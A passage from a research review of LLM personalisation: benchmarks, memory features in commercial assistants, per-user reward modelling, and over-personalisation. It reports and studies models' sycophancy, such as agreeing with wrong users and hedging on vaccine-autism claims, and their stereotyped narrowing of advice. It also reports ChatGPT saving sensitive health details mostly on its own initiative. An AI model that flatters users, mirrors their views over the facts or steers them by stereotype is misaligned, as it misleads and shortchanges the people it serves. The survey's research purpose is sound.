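| GPT-4o-mini | 0.468 | 0.374 | 0.471 | 0.534 |

The last column shows results for PlanPers, in which a separate model, trained on thousands of rubrics, predicts which points the asker will care about, and the answering model uses this plan. Salemi and Zamani report improvements of up to 39 per cent, which is the difference between the first and last columns for Gemma. Retrieving the asker's old posts, without a plan, improved Gemma's score by 22 per cent, Qwen's by 3 per cent and GPT-4o-mini's by less than 1 per cent. On lifestyle questions it slightly lowered Qwen's and GPT-4o-mini's scores. The planner must have learned a good deal from the rubrics about what askers in general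 want to know, so not all of its gain comes from personalisation.

Every model did worse with another user's history than with no history. Salemi and Zamani take this as evidence that the histories are specific to their users, but the change of subject could also explain it, as in LongLaMP's test with random texts.

The rubric also contains only things the asker wrote down, which a real user could include in the request. When the researchers gave the model the true rubric as its plan, scores rose to roughly one and a half to two times those with the trained planner. (They describe these as gains of 155 to 208 per cent, but gains that large would put some scores above the maximum of 1, so the figures are presumably ratios.) An assistant that asks "Is your water hard?" may therefore do better than one that tries to infer the answer from old posts.

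Finally, the score measures only coverage. It does not penalise factual errors or irrelevant material, so a long answer that mentions every common concern can score well even if it uses no information about the asker. In *CoPA*, Su, Liu and colleagues address this last problem by starting from cases where a person's choice went against their community's consensus. They derived six factors for judging answers from these cases and built a benchmark with 1,985 user profiles.

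### Teaching a model from the rubric

A single score for a whole answer gives a model little information about which words helped. *Learning from Natural Language Feedback for Personalized Question Answering* (2025) replaces the score with written criticism. GRASP, a method from September 2026, instead gives the model feedback on every token. Qiu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Aware On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Personalization*, describe how it works:

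1. Two copies of one model receive the question and ten of the asker's old posts. One copy, the teacher, also receives the rubric and stays frozen.
2. The other copy, the student, writes an answer.
3. At each position in that answer, both copies assign probabilities to every possible next token, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

The quantity that training lowers is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over the answer:

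Σ p_T(v) log [p_T(v) / p_S(v)],

where the sum runs over all tokens *v*, and p_T and p_S are the teacher's and student's probabilities. In one example, the student had written "Given your". Before training, it gave the next word, "cat", a probability of 0.00004. The teacher gave it 0.99, and after training the student gave it 0.87, without seeing the rubric.

A teacher's answer can miss part of its rubric, so Qiu and colleagues first have the teacher answer each training question and keep only the questions where its answer covers every point in the rubric. The table shows average test scores. IAP is an earlier method that uses the rubric score as a reward for reinforcement learning.

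| Model | No history | Retrieval | PlanPers | IAP | GRASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 0.350 | 0.405 | 0.461 | 0.398 | 0.526 |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 0.422 | 0.428 | 0.464 | 0.484 | 0.536 |
| Qwen 2.5 (14B) | 0.443 | 0.450 | 0.526 | 0.499 | 0.566 |
| Qwen 3 (4B) | 0.501 | 0.518 | 0.614 | 0.500 | 0.618 |

GRASP has the best average for all four models, but its lead nearly disappears on Qwen 3, the newest. On that model, PlanPers does better than GRASP on questions about society and culture. Qwen 3 without any history beats the much larger Qwen 2.5 with retrieval, so a better general model can help more than a user's old posts.

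Qiu and colleagues also trained the system with rubrics shuffled between questions. Gemma's score fell to 0.405, the same as with plain retrieval, and no other model beat plain retrieval either. The rubric therefore has to match, but a shuffled rubric belongs to a different question as well as a different person, so the drop doesn't show that the model learned about individuals. Training and testing GRASP without the old posts would show how much of its gain depends on them.

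### PrefEval and PersonaMem: using what a user has revealed

Other benchmarks give the model a conversation that reveals a preference and test whether a later answer respects it. In PrefEval, Zhao and colleagues (2025) paired 3,000 preferences with questions on 20 topics and put unrelated conversation between them. After only ten turns, most of the models they tested, which are now old, followed the preference less than 10 per cent of the time unless something reminded them of it. Some of PrefEval's preferences are implicit, but none change over time, as Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) note in their comparison of benchmarks in *PersonaMem-v2*.

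*Know Me, Respond to Me* (Jiang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first PersonaMem, a benchmark that focuses mainly on changing preferences. It uses 20 invented people and more than 180 simulated chat histories. A user might say that they like pizza, report a gluten allergy several sessions later, and then ask for dinner ideas. The model has to choose the one reply out of four that fits the user's current situation. The benchmark has about 6,000 questions of seven types. In April 2025, the best models scored about 52 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Models were good at recalling why a preference had changed (72 per cent on average across 15 models) but much worse at applying what they knew about a user to a new kind of task.

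PersonaMem-v2 has 1,000 invented people, more than 20,000 preferences and 5,000 test questions. Its users seldom state what they like, but they reveal it in passing, for example by asking the assistant to polish an email that mentions where they eat. OpenAI models, including GPT-5, scored between 37 and 48 per cent. Removing irrelevant conversation, which cut the input from 128,000 tokens to 32,000, didn't help significantly, so the models seem to have more trouble interpreting the clues than finding them.

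Accuracy was 49 per cent for preferences that fit the stereotype of the user's background, 42 per cent for neutral ones and 33 per cent for those that went against it. The models evidently filled gaps with stereotypes of similar people. Accuracy was only 17.5 per cent on questions that required recognising that a preference belonged to someone else, as when a user pastes in a friend's message.

The third version, *PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), was released in August 2026 and starts from more than a million records of social media activity. To protect privacy, each of its 200 users is a blend of about ten real people with similar interests. GPT-5.5 then wrote their personalities, posts and chats. The tasks include recommending posts and acting on the user's behalf. Claude Opus 4.8, working as an agent that searches the user's files, had the best overall score, 53.7 per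 cent. GPT-5.5 scored 53.4 per cent when it read the whole history, using 417,000 tokens per request. With a short written memory, it used 5,300 tokens and scored 49.4 per cent.

PersonaMem-v3 also scores advice and ghostwriting separately, and different systems lead on each:

| System | Answering the user's question | Replying to a friend as the user |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 with a written memory | 57.7 | 69.2 |
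| Claude Opus 4.8 as an agent | 48.9 | 78.3 |

These were the top scores in their columns among the eight set-ups tested. The second task also requires a reply that fits the friend's message, so it tests more than style. Still, the set-up that was best at writing as the user was only fifth-best at answering the user.

### Training towards one person's preferences

A reward model, which learns from people's choices between pairs of answers, gives each answer a number, r(x, y). Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the probability that a rater prefers answer *a* to answer *b* is

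P(a ≻ b | x) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Training adjusts *r* to lower −log P for the answers that raters chose. The formula contains no term for who the rater was.

Suppose Ana and Ben each compare a short answer with a long one 100 times. Ana picks the short answer 90 times and Ben picks it 10 times. In the pooled data the short answer wins half the comparisons, so the best-fitting difference in reward is zero. The pooled model treats their disagreement as noise and predicts each choice no better than a coin toss, with an average loss of ln 2, or 0.69. Separate models would fit a difference of ln 9, or 2.20, for Ana and −2.20 for Ben, and the loss would fall to 0.33 because each person's choices are quite predictable.

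Unequal participation makes this worse. If Ana supplies 300 comparisons and Ben 100, the short answer wins 280 out of 400, or 70 per cent, and its reward is 0.85 higher. An assistant trained to maximise that reward will tend to give everyone short answers, including Ben, who rejects them nine times out of ten. More data in the same proportions would only make the reward estimate more precise. Pooling does preserve preferences that Ana and Ben share, including any liking for answers that agree with them.

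One remedy is to train a separate reward model rᵤ for each user, but few people would supply enough comparisons. Even if Ana made 20 comparisons about length alone, the estimate of how often she prefers short answers would have a standard error of about 7 percentage points. She also has preferences about tone, detail and much else.

A cheaper option is to share most of the model:

rᵤ(x, y) = **w**ᵤ · **φ**(x, y).

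Here **φ** is a list of features that the system learns from everyone, and **w**ᵤ holds one person's weights. If one feature is 1 for short answers and 0 for long ones, a weight of 2.20 reproduces Ana's choices and −2.20 reproduces Ben's. With eight features, the system fits only eight numbers per person, and what it learns from questions about kettles carries over to questions about holidays.

Latent-variable models don't need to fit anything for a new user. In variational preference learning, which Poddar and colleagues introduced in 2024, an encoder reads a few of the user's comparisons and estimates a vector **z**, and the reward becomes r(x, y, **z**). Because a few comparisons leave much uncertain, the encoder produces a probability distribution *q* over possible vectors. Training maximises

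E[log P(choices | **z**)] − β KL(q(**z** | comparisons) ‖ p(**z**)).

The first term rewards accurate predictions of the user's choices. The second keeps *q* close to a common starting distribution *p*. For a user who hasn't compared any answers yet, the system has only *p*. If Ana has only compared short answers with long ones, the model can still guess what tone she likes from other people who share her preference for short answers. This is useful on average, but the same kind of guess fails for users in PersonaMem-v2 who don't fit the stereotype.

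PersonaMem-v2 also shows how to train for individual preferences without comparisons from the eventual user. Its people are invented, so their preferences are known, and an answer that fits them can earn a reward. Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B in this way to read a conversation in eight chunks and update a memory after each one:

Mᵢ = f(Cᵢ, Mᵢ₋₁),

where Cᵢ is the chunk and Mᵢ the memory, a readable text of at most 2,048 tokens. The model then answers from the memory alone. It scored 55.2 per cent on multiple-choice questions and 60.7 per cent on open ones, compared with 45.6 and 46.2 for GPT-5-Chat. GPT-5 generated the data, and copies of GPT-5-Chat judged the open answers both in training and in the final test, so the second comparison may partly reflect the judge's tastes. The multiple-choice result doesn't have that problem, though the small model had practised on 18,000 similar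 questions.

| Approach | What each user must supply |
|---|---|
| Separate reward model | Many comparisons, covering every kind of preference |
| Shared features, personal weights | Enough comparisons to fit a few numbers |
| Latent-variable reward model | A few comparisons, with no further training |
| GRASP | Past questions; only the people in the training data supply descriptions of their needs |
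| PersonaMem-v2's trained memory | Ordinary conversations |

### Memory in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini

Commercial assistants rely mainly on ordinary conversations too. ChatGPT can save a detail at the user's request, or without being asked if the detail seems likely to be useful later. Users can read, change and delete what it saves. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) summarises OpenAI's policy as favouring lasting preferences and recurring tasks over trivia, and excluding sensitive data, such as race, religion and health, unless the user explicitly asks ChatGPT to remember it.

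ChatGPT saves a memory by calling a tool named "bio" with a short sentence such as "User wants to focus on improving self-regulation." The system can then include these sentences in later conversations. Since April 2025, ChatGPT has also been able to draw on past chats directly, and Google gave Gemini a similar ability in August 2025. Claude's memory, which Anthropic introduced that autumn, is a summary of past chats that the user can edit. Each project has its own summary.

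### What ChatGPT saved

Dash and colleagues looked for saved memory entries in data donated by 80 regular ChatGPT users, who had used their right under European data protection law (the GDPR) to get a copy of the data the company held about them. The researchers searched the files for calls to the bio tool and found 2,050 entries from 1,058 conversations by 65 of the participants.

Only 84 entries, or 4 per cent, followed a request to remember or forget something. ChatGPT initiated the other 96 per cent. The researchers identified requests by searching for phrases such as "remember", "note that" and "add to memory". The examples they list are all in English, but more than 60 per cent of the participants lived in Europe, many of them in Germany, Italy, France or Spain. The search may therefore have missed some requests, though probably not enough to change the finding that ChatGPT initiated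 most entries.

GPT-4o then classified the entries:

| Content | Share of entries |
|---|---|
| Psychological information | 52% |
| Personal data, as the GDPR defines it | 28% |
| Special-category data, such as health or religion | 7% |

The broad label "psychological" covers emotions and beliefs, but 73 per cent of these entries concerned desires, a category that includes simple preferences. The classification of personal data is less certain, because GPT-4o agreed with human annotators only 74 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent for the psychological categories. Even so, 35 per cent of participants had health information in memory, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's policy unless they had asked for it to be stored.

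Dash and colleagues conclude that the entries are mostly faithful, because 84 per cent of their content appears in the user's chat history. That figure is based on matching words, and a long history will contain most common words anyway. A better measure is GPT-4o's rating of whether each entry follows from the history. GPT-4o rated 77 per cent as stated or paraphrased, 14 per cent as reasonable inferences, and 9 per cent as weakly supported or unsupported. One user asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana", which is likely but not certain. An adviser that relies on such entries will sometimes tailor its answers to a preference the user doesn't have.

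The researchers also trained open models to reword a request before it reaches the assistant, so that it reveals less about the person. For example, "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?" More than 94 per cent of the reworded requests no longer tied the sensitive detail to the user. They kept the general subject but could lose useful context. The reworded question about cannabis doesn't show whether the user is trying to quit, worried about a friend or writing an essay.

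## Over-personalisation: when personal details change an answer they should not

An accurate memory of the user can still make an assistant's answer worse. In an example from *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, a user whose profile described them as a retired police officer asked what GDP measures. Claude Haiku 4.5 defined GDP correctly but then, "given your background as a retired police officer", compared it to the crime statistics that measure a city's safety.

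Over-personalisation occurs when personal context changes an answer in a way the task does not warrant. It takes three main forms. The answer may include personal facts that are irrelevant to the request. It may leave out options that would suit the user, because the model associates similar people with other options. Or it may agree with the user too readily, which is sycophancy.

### One illness, three questions

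Suppose a user's profile says she takes insulin for type 1 diabetes. If she asks for 15 per cent of 80, the answer is 12, and it should not mention her diabetes unless she is working out a dose. If she asks for a plan for a week in Lisbon, a note about keeping insulin cool would help, but planning the week around hospitals would not. If she asks how to start running, her diabetes should affect the whole answer, because exercise can lower blood sugar dangerously in people who take insulin. Leaving diabetes out of the running advice would be a much worse mistake than mentioning it in the percentage calculation.

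*How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) labels such cases "Ignore", "Support" or "Dominate". The sum is an "Ignore" case, where the personal fact should not affect the answer. The holiday is a "Support" case, where the answer should combine general suggestions with a few that reflect the fact. The running plan is a "Dominate" case, where the fact should govern the answer.

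The same illness can lead to the other two forms of over-personalisation. Recommending only gentle walks narrows her options, since some people with type 1 diabetes run marathons. The model would be too agreeable if it accepted her claim that diabetes rules out running.

Evaluators can easily check whether a personal fact changed an answer by removing it from the prompt and comparing the results, but whether the change was warranted is a matter of judgement and can depend on details outside the user's profile. For example, a user who asks about a week in Lisbon might be planning it as a present for her parents, in which case her own preferences may be irrelevant.

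### RPEval: recognising what to ignore

Feng and colleagues built the RPEval benchmark around their three labels. They generated everyday requests, then wrote preferences to fit each label. For example, one request for audio to fall asleep to is paired with a preference for music with a strong rhythm, which the model should ignore. The data set has 8,255 examples, including a test set of 953 that people checked.

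The table shows the share of correct labels when the model sees one preference. The last column shows how often the model labelled every preference correctly when a request came with several.

| | Ignore | Support | Dominate | All | Several preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.06 | 0.84 | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.38 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.06 |
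| GPT-4.1 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.06 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 | 0.58 | 0.82 | 0.51 | 0.02 |

The models rarely ignored a preference, even though they were instructed in the prompt to judge whether each one applied. Feng and colleagues conclude that more capable models are worse at this, but the pattern is weak. GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, but the smallest model, Qwen2.5-7B, did worst of all.

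Their remedy, RP-Reasoner, treats the wording of a request as evidence of what the user wants. For each possible use *i* of the memory *m*, given the request *q*, it estimates

P(i | q, m) ∝ P(q | i, m) × P(i | m).

The first term on the right is the probability that someone who wanted *i* would have phrased the request this way. Someone who wanted pounding drums at bedtime would probably have asked for them, so a plain request for sleep audio is evidence that the preference doesn't apply. The second term is how plausible the wish is before considering the request. Language models can't calculate these probabilities reliably, so RP-Reasoner uses ranks instead. The model writes the request that each kind of user would have made and ranks the possible uses by how close these requests are to the real one. It then ranks the same uses by plausibility, and the system picks the use with the lowest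 sum of the two ranks.

In written answers to requests with several preferences, RP-Reasoner handled every preference correctly 24 per cent of the time, compared with 6.7 per cent for step-by-step reasoning. The average severity of errors fell from 3.5 to 2.5 on a five-point scale. Feng and colleagues also report that it resolved about 80 per cent of failures collected from a commercial assistant. However, only part of that result is due to the method, because an ordinary prompt handled 55 per cent of the individual preferences in those cases correctly, compared with 83 per cent for RP-Reasoner.

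### OP-Bench: what memory systems add

Hu, Long and colleagues (2026), in *OP-Bench*, tested complete memory systems. They wrote 1,700 requests for 20 speakers from LoCoMo, the collection of long conversations that Jiang and colleagues used to test PPRO. There are three groups:

- **Irrelevance (418 requests):** Someone who often discusses cooking asks how HTTP differs from HTTPS. A hundred of these requests are bait, which seems related to the user but isn't, as when a software engineer asks how to entertain a six-year-old nephew.
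- **Sycophancy (400 requests):** The user states a falsehood, makes an extreme moral claim or asks the assistant to recall a conversation that never took place.
- **Repetition (882 requests):** The user asks different questions about one interest. The score is 1 minus the average cosine similarity of the answers' embeddings, so it falls if the same memories keep turning up. This is a relative of narrowing, measured across answers instead of within one.

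An LLM judge scores the first two groups. The table gives results for GPT-4o-mini on a scale of 0 to 100, where higher is better. MemU is a system that organises and summarises memories.

| Memory | Unrelated | Bait | Repetition | False facts | Moral claims | False memories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9 | 99.6 | 71.9 | 81.0 | 83.4 | 68.5 |
| Plain retrieval | 77.6 | 59.0 | 63.3 | 38.6 | 43.4 | 26.8 |
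| MemU | 38.0 | 37.4 | 54.0 | 37.8 | 47.6 | 22.3 |
| MemU with a relevance filter | 79.5 | 49.8 | 63.2 | 51.0 | 49.6 | 26.4 |

Hu and colleagues report that memory lowered the overall score by 26.2 to 61.1 per cent across six models and five memory systems. These overall scores don't all follow from the group scores by the same formula. If the three groups are weighted equally throughout, the drops are still large, at about 32 to 54 per cent.

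The way Hu and colleagues chose the requests also makes the drops larger. Reviewers compared answers written with and without memory, and kept a request only if they found the answer with memory inappropriate. They kept about 40 per cent of the candidates. OP-Bench therefore measures how models do on requests where memory is known to lead to inappropriate answers, not how common such requests are. The prompt also includes instructions to act as the user's friend and make the reply "personalized and engaging".

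The memory systems contributed to the problem by returning items even when nothing they held was related to the request. The models then gave these items more than twice as much attention as the request, after adjustment for length. MemOS was the best at answering LoCoMo's questions about past conversations, with an F1 of 44.1 against 34.1 for plain retrieval, but it over-personalised more.

A similarity threshold can't solve this, because bait requests resemble the memories they retrieve. Hu and colleagues instead propose Self-ReCheck, in which a language model checks each retrieved memory separately and passes on only those that would help with the request. With Qwen3-8B, it raised OP-Bench scores by an average of 29 per cent and recall on LoCoMo by 3 per cent. The last row of the table shows a similar filter, whose prompt includes worked examples of how to judge relevance. This filter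 repaired much of the damage on unrelated requests but hardly helped with moral claims or false memories.

An even simpler remedy is to change how the prompt lists the memories. Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026) grouped them by area of life, such as work or health, in *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*. Their best format reduced leakage from one area into another by an average of 8.8 per cent across seven models.

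### PRISK: separating the profile from the memory

The GDP example comes from PRISK, a test that separates the effect of a user profile from that of retrieved memories. Each of 13 models answers with no personal context, with a profile, with memories, and with both. The profile lists ten attributes, including age, job, income, health, mood and a stated preference. The researchers took some profiles from Reddit posts and generated the rest. The memories are simulated conversations that touch on the subject of the request without helping to answer it. For example, a question about the causes of the French Revolution comes with a memory of enjoying the food in Paris.

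GPT-5.1 acts as the judge. Each form of over-personalisation gets a separate score from 0 to 100, and a higher score means less over-personalisation.

To measure irrelevant use of personal details, the judge gives each answer a mark *s* from 1 (it uses irrelevant details) to 5 (it uses none), and the formula 100 × (*s* − 1)/4 converts the mark to a scale from 0 to 100.

To measure narrowing, the researchers combined 50 profiles with 100 requests for advice. They pooled the suggestions made to all 50 people, and a language model marked which ones would be useful to each person. The score is the percentage of a person's useful options that appear in their own answers. One person had 16 useful options and their answers included seven, for a score of 44.

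There are two tests for sycophancy. For agreement sycophancy, the model responds to people whom a Reddit community found to be in the wrong, and the judge checks whether the model tells them so. For perspective sycophancy, a user with a stated preference asks a neutral question on the same subject, and the judge compares the answer with a generic one. For example, when a user who likes pragmatism and finds German idealism deliberately obscure asked for an evaluation of Hegel, GPT-5.4 replied that Hegel "often seems to turn insight into fog".

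These are the average scores for the 13 models:

| Context | Irrelevant use | Narrowing | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9 | 81.3 | 86.9 |
| Profile | 50.9 | 43.5 | 30.9 |
| Memories | 95.4 | 55.0 | 67.3 |
| Both | 54.0 | 39.6 | 25.3 |

The headline figures in the paper, average declines of 45.9, 41.7 and 61.7 per cent, are the differences between the first and last rows, so they are really percentage points. Individual models varied widely:

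| Model | Irrelevant use, profile | Narrowing, no context | Narrowing, profile | Sycophancy, no context | Sycophancy, profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 97.3 | 86.5 | 46.9 | 99.5 | 64.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.3 | 87.4 | 34.2 | 76.2 | 10.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0 | 83.0 | 35.1 | 52.1 | 6.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26.5 | 86.2 | 40.1 | 49.0 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 47.6 | 84.1 | 49.5 | 99.8 | 38.0 |
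| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79.8 | 77.8 | 47.1 | 99.8 | 59.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.7 | 71.3 | 37.0 | 55.1 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.1 | 78.9 | 36.4 | 99.5 | 37.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 45.5 | 80.0 | 40.6 | 99.8 | 40.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 46.8 | 83.5 | 45.1 | 99.3 | 26.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 55.5 | 78.7 | 49.8 | 100 | 36.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 53.0 | 81.6 | 52.9 | 100 | 34.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 60.0 | 77.8 | 50.4 | 100 | 46.5 |

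A model can avoid one form of over-personalisation and still show others. GPT-5.4 seldom mentioned irrelevant facts, but it had the lowest score for avoiding narrowing and one of the lowest for avoiding sycophancy. Profiles also reduced accuracy by up to 4.3 points on standard tests of mathematics, common sense and general knowledge.

The sycophancy scores are the hardest to interpret. They seem to cover only the perspective test, because Gemini 2.5 Flash scores 99.8 without context even though it wrongly sided with 67.5 per cent of the Reddit users. (A profile raised that figure by a further 19.5 per cent, presumably meaning points.) Four models score between 49 and 76 without context, but an answer can't lean towards a preference that the model hasn't seen. The judge must be penalising something else in those answers, perhaps a more opinionated style. The scoring guide also gives the lowest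 mark to any answer that explicitly mentions the user's preference, so a balanced answer that names the preference could score zero. The drop from a model's own baseline is therefore more informative than the score, but even the drop probably overstates the bias.

A shorter list of options is not a fault in itself, since a good adviser selects. The more worrying result is which options disappeared. When people asked about ways to earn extra income, the models steered those aged 22 or under towards online surveys and small digital tasks, and women towards selling crafts. They suggested consulting less often to people in poor physical health, although it pays better and many of them could do it. This analysis covers a single question, with dozens of options and many attributes, so some of the differences may be due to chance, but the patterns suggest that the models selected options partly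 on the basis of stereotypes.

### The profile as the main driver

To compare the two kinds of context, the researchers fitted a mixed-effects model, a regression that allows each combination of person and question to have its own starting level:

score = β₀ + β₁ · profile + β₂ · memory + β₃ · (profile × memory) + u + ε.

"Profile" and "memory" are 1 when that context is present and 0 otherwise, *u* adjusts for the particular person and question, and ε is the remaining error. The researchers used 200 combinations for each form and tested each combination under all four conditions.

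| Form | Scale | Profile (β₁) | Memory (β₂) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant use | 1 to 5 | −2.05 | −0.01 |
| Narrowing | 0 to 1 | −0.055 | −0.025 |
| Sycophancy | 1 to 5 | −2.08 | −0.56 |

Every effect is statistically significant except memory's effect on irrelevant use. The interaction β₃ is positive for every form, so the two kinds of context together do less damage than the sum of their separate effects. For sycophancy, β₃ is 0.33, so the combined drop is 2.31 instead of 2.64.

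The design somewhat favours this result. The profile is always in the prompt and states the user's preference, whereas memories are included only if a separate step decides that the request needs them. For a question about GDP, they may never have reached the model. The effect on narrowing is also puzzling, because the drop here is only 5.5 points (0.055), compared with 38 in the main results. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

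In a further experiment, reversing the user's stated preference, so that someone who had favoured A over B now favoured B over A, flipped 94.8 per cent of the responses to the opposite side. This is better evidence that the content of a profile matters, because the reversal would have made little difference if the models had only become more opinionated whenever they saw a profile. The tendency to take sides is also widespread across profiles. Among 1,000 questions that had produced sycophantic answers, 57.8 per cent produced them for at least three-quarters of the profiles tried, and only 5.5 per cent for a quarter or fewer.

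Six people checked 102 of the judge's decisions. On average, they agreed with 89.7 per cent of those on irrelevant use, 84.8 per cent on sycophancy and 84.4 per cent on which options were useful. For irrelevant use and sycophancy, they saw the judge's score and reasons and said whether these were sound, which makes agreement easier to reach than if they had scored independently.

### Why a relevance check is not enough

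PRISK tests a two-step remedy. The model first reasons about whether it needs the profile and memories to answer the request, then writes the answer. The table shows scores with both kinds of context, before and after adding the reasoning step.

| Model | Irrelevant use | Narrowing | Narrowing, no context | Sycophancy | Sycophancy, no context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 96.5 → 100 | 39.1 → 45.4 | 86.5 | 20.3 → 48.0 | 99.5 |
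| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.6 → 91.0 | 30.6 → 38.9 | 83.0 | 1.4 → 42.5 | 52.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 51.7 → 96.5 | 36.6 → 42.1 | 84.1 | 24.1 → 56.0 | 99.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79.1 → 85.5 | 46.9 → 53.1 | 77.8 | 14.9 → 34.0 | 99.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.5 → 81.0 | 22.1 → 36.3 | 71.3 | 0.4 → 21.0 | 55.1 |

Irrelevant use of personal details nearly disappeared in some models, but narrowing hardly improved. Sycophancy improved more than narrowing but stayed far from the baseline in every model except Claude Haiku 4.5, which had a low baseline.

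The researchers suggest that personal context changes the model's whole range of possible answers, so deleting explicit mentions of it isn't enough. Part of the result may have a simpler explanation. Someone's age and health do affect how they might earn extra money, so a relevance check correctly lets the profile through. The model then wrongly uses the profile to rule out consulting.

*PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) shows that a preference can be relevant to a request even when it should not guide the answer. Each of its 1,227 test pairs keeps the user's preference and request the same but changes the situation, so that the preference should guide only one of the two answers. In one pair, the user accepts only single-origin pour-over coffee and asks what to buy at a market. The user has plenty of credit on a wristband in one version, but only enough for the self-serve urn in the other.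 An automatic relevance check approved the preference in both situations for 98.6 per cent of pairs. It was right about relevance, since the preference in the example is about coffee both times.

When eight recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, wrote their own answers, they used the preference in both situations in 71 to 92 per cent of pairs. Both answers suited their situations in only 4 to 18 per cent of pairs. The models did better when they chose from four prepared replies. For example, Claude Opus 5 picked the urn coffee from the list, but when it wrote its own answer, it told the user to skip the urn and visit another shop later. Some coffee drinkers would welcome that advice, so the scoring is a little strict. Lu and colleagues also left out answers that covered both possibilities, which are sometimes the most sensible. With a stricter prompt, GPT-6 Astra used the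 preference in both situations in 54 per cent of pairs, down from 71 per cent.

Making a model more cautious about applying preferences can also make it apply them less often where they fit. *BenchPreS* (2026) reports that models that apply preferences more often where they fit also misapply them more often. The models apparently differ in how strongly they apply preferences in general, not in how well they recognise when a preference fits.

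### Do users mind?

The PRISK researchers accept that users may welcome some of the changes their test counts against a model. A remark about someone's mood is out of place in a definition of GDP but might be welcome from a companion app. They asked annotators to rate the usefulness of answers from 1 to 5:

| Context | Irrelevant-use questions | Narrowing questions | Sycophancy questions |
|---|---|---|---|
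| None | 3.1 | 4.6 | 3.9 |
| Profile | 3.4 | 4.5 | 4.1 |
| Memories | 3.8 | 4.4 | 4.0 |
| Both | 3.6 | 4.3 | 3.8 |

Large changes in behaviour evidently produced only small changes in perceived usefulness. On the irrelevant-use questions, the raters preferred the answers with personal context. But the answers they rated highest came from the memory condition and contained hardly any irrelevant details, so the raters may not have been rewarding those details. Judging by the published percentages, each cell had about 50 ratings, too few to draw much from a difference of 0.2. Ratings are also a poor test of narrowing, because someone who reads a list of suggestions can't see what it leaves out.

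The annotators were rating answers for other people. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people judged answers to their own past ChatGPT questions. The same model answered each question twice, once with memories from that person's profile and once without. The researchers showed people the pairs of answers in which memory had made the most difference.

| Instruction to the model | Preferred the answer with memory | Preferred the answer without | About the same |
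|---|---|---|---|
| Use memories sparingly | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
| Use them where relevant | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Use them whenever possible | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |

People were about evenly divided on ordinary personalisation and disliked heavier personalisation more. With the ordinary instruction, they preferred Claude Opus 5's answers with memory by 48.1 to 36.5 per cent, but preferred Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers without it by 59.5 to 30.7 per cent. People who repeated the comparison three days later made the same choice only 68 per cent of the time.

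LLM judges given the same memories chose the personalised answer substantially more often than the users did. A developer who tunes an assistant using such judges would probably end up with more personalisation than its users want.

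## Sycophancy: does personal context make models agree too much?

In most tests, models correct users less often when they have personal context. The size of the effect varies widely. Some models hardly change, while on one benchmark two-thirds of the models fail on more than 95 per cent of the items. Differences between models explain part of this range, and much of the rest comes from how researchers define sycophancy and how plainly the context states the user's opinion.

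### When agreement is a fault

A user might tell an assistant that her kettle's lid sticks, that she likes weak tea, and that boiling water twice makes it poisonous. The assistant has no reason to dispute the lid or the tea, but it should correct the false claim about water. A test that counted every "yes" as sycophancy would penalise the assistant for accepting the first two statements as well as the third.

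*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, counts only inappropriate agreement, which means endorsing a claim, preference or self-assessment when the situation calls for correction, qualification or resistance. The method first gives the user's claim one of seven labels, such as valid, invalid, contested (experts disagree) or unverifiable (a personal experience, such as being shouted at by a boss). An LLM judge then rates the response on a seven-point scale, from a strong challenge (0) to an explicit endorsement (6). The response counts as sycophantic only if it fails to challenge a claim that warrants a challenge.

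By this standard, a model can be sycophantic without openly agreeing. In one of the study's examples, a user asks how vaccines cause autism. A model that mentions "various theories" and calls the matter "still debated" does not endorse the claim, but it also does not correct the false belief.

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two forms of sycophancy. In agreement sycophancy, the model excessively mirrors the user's positive self-image by giving overly agreeable or flattering answers. In perspective sycophancy, the model excessively mirrors the user's viewpoint. For example, it could describe a tax policy in the terms a conservative user would choose, without endorsing conservatism. One answer can show both forms.

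Checking the user's claim works well for agreement sycophancy and less well for perspective sycophancy, because a slanted account may contain no false statement to challenge. Jain and colleagues accept that deciding when a model mirrors a viewpoint too much requires a value judgement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring doesn't cover questions of advice, taste or values that have no reference answer.

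### The argument, and what it leaves out

The usual reason to expect more sycophancy from personalised models runs as follows:

1. Personal context tells the model what the user thinks.
2. Models tend to match what they know the user thinks.
3. So a model with personal context will correct the user less often than the same model without it.

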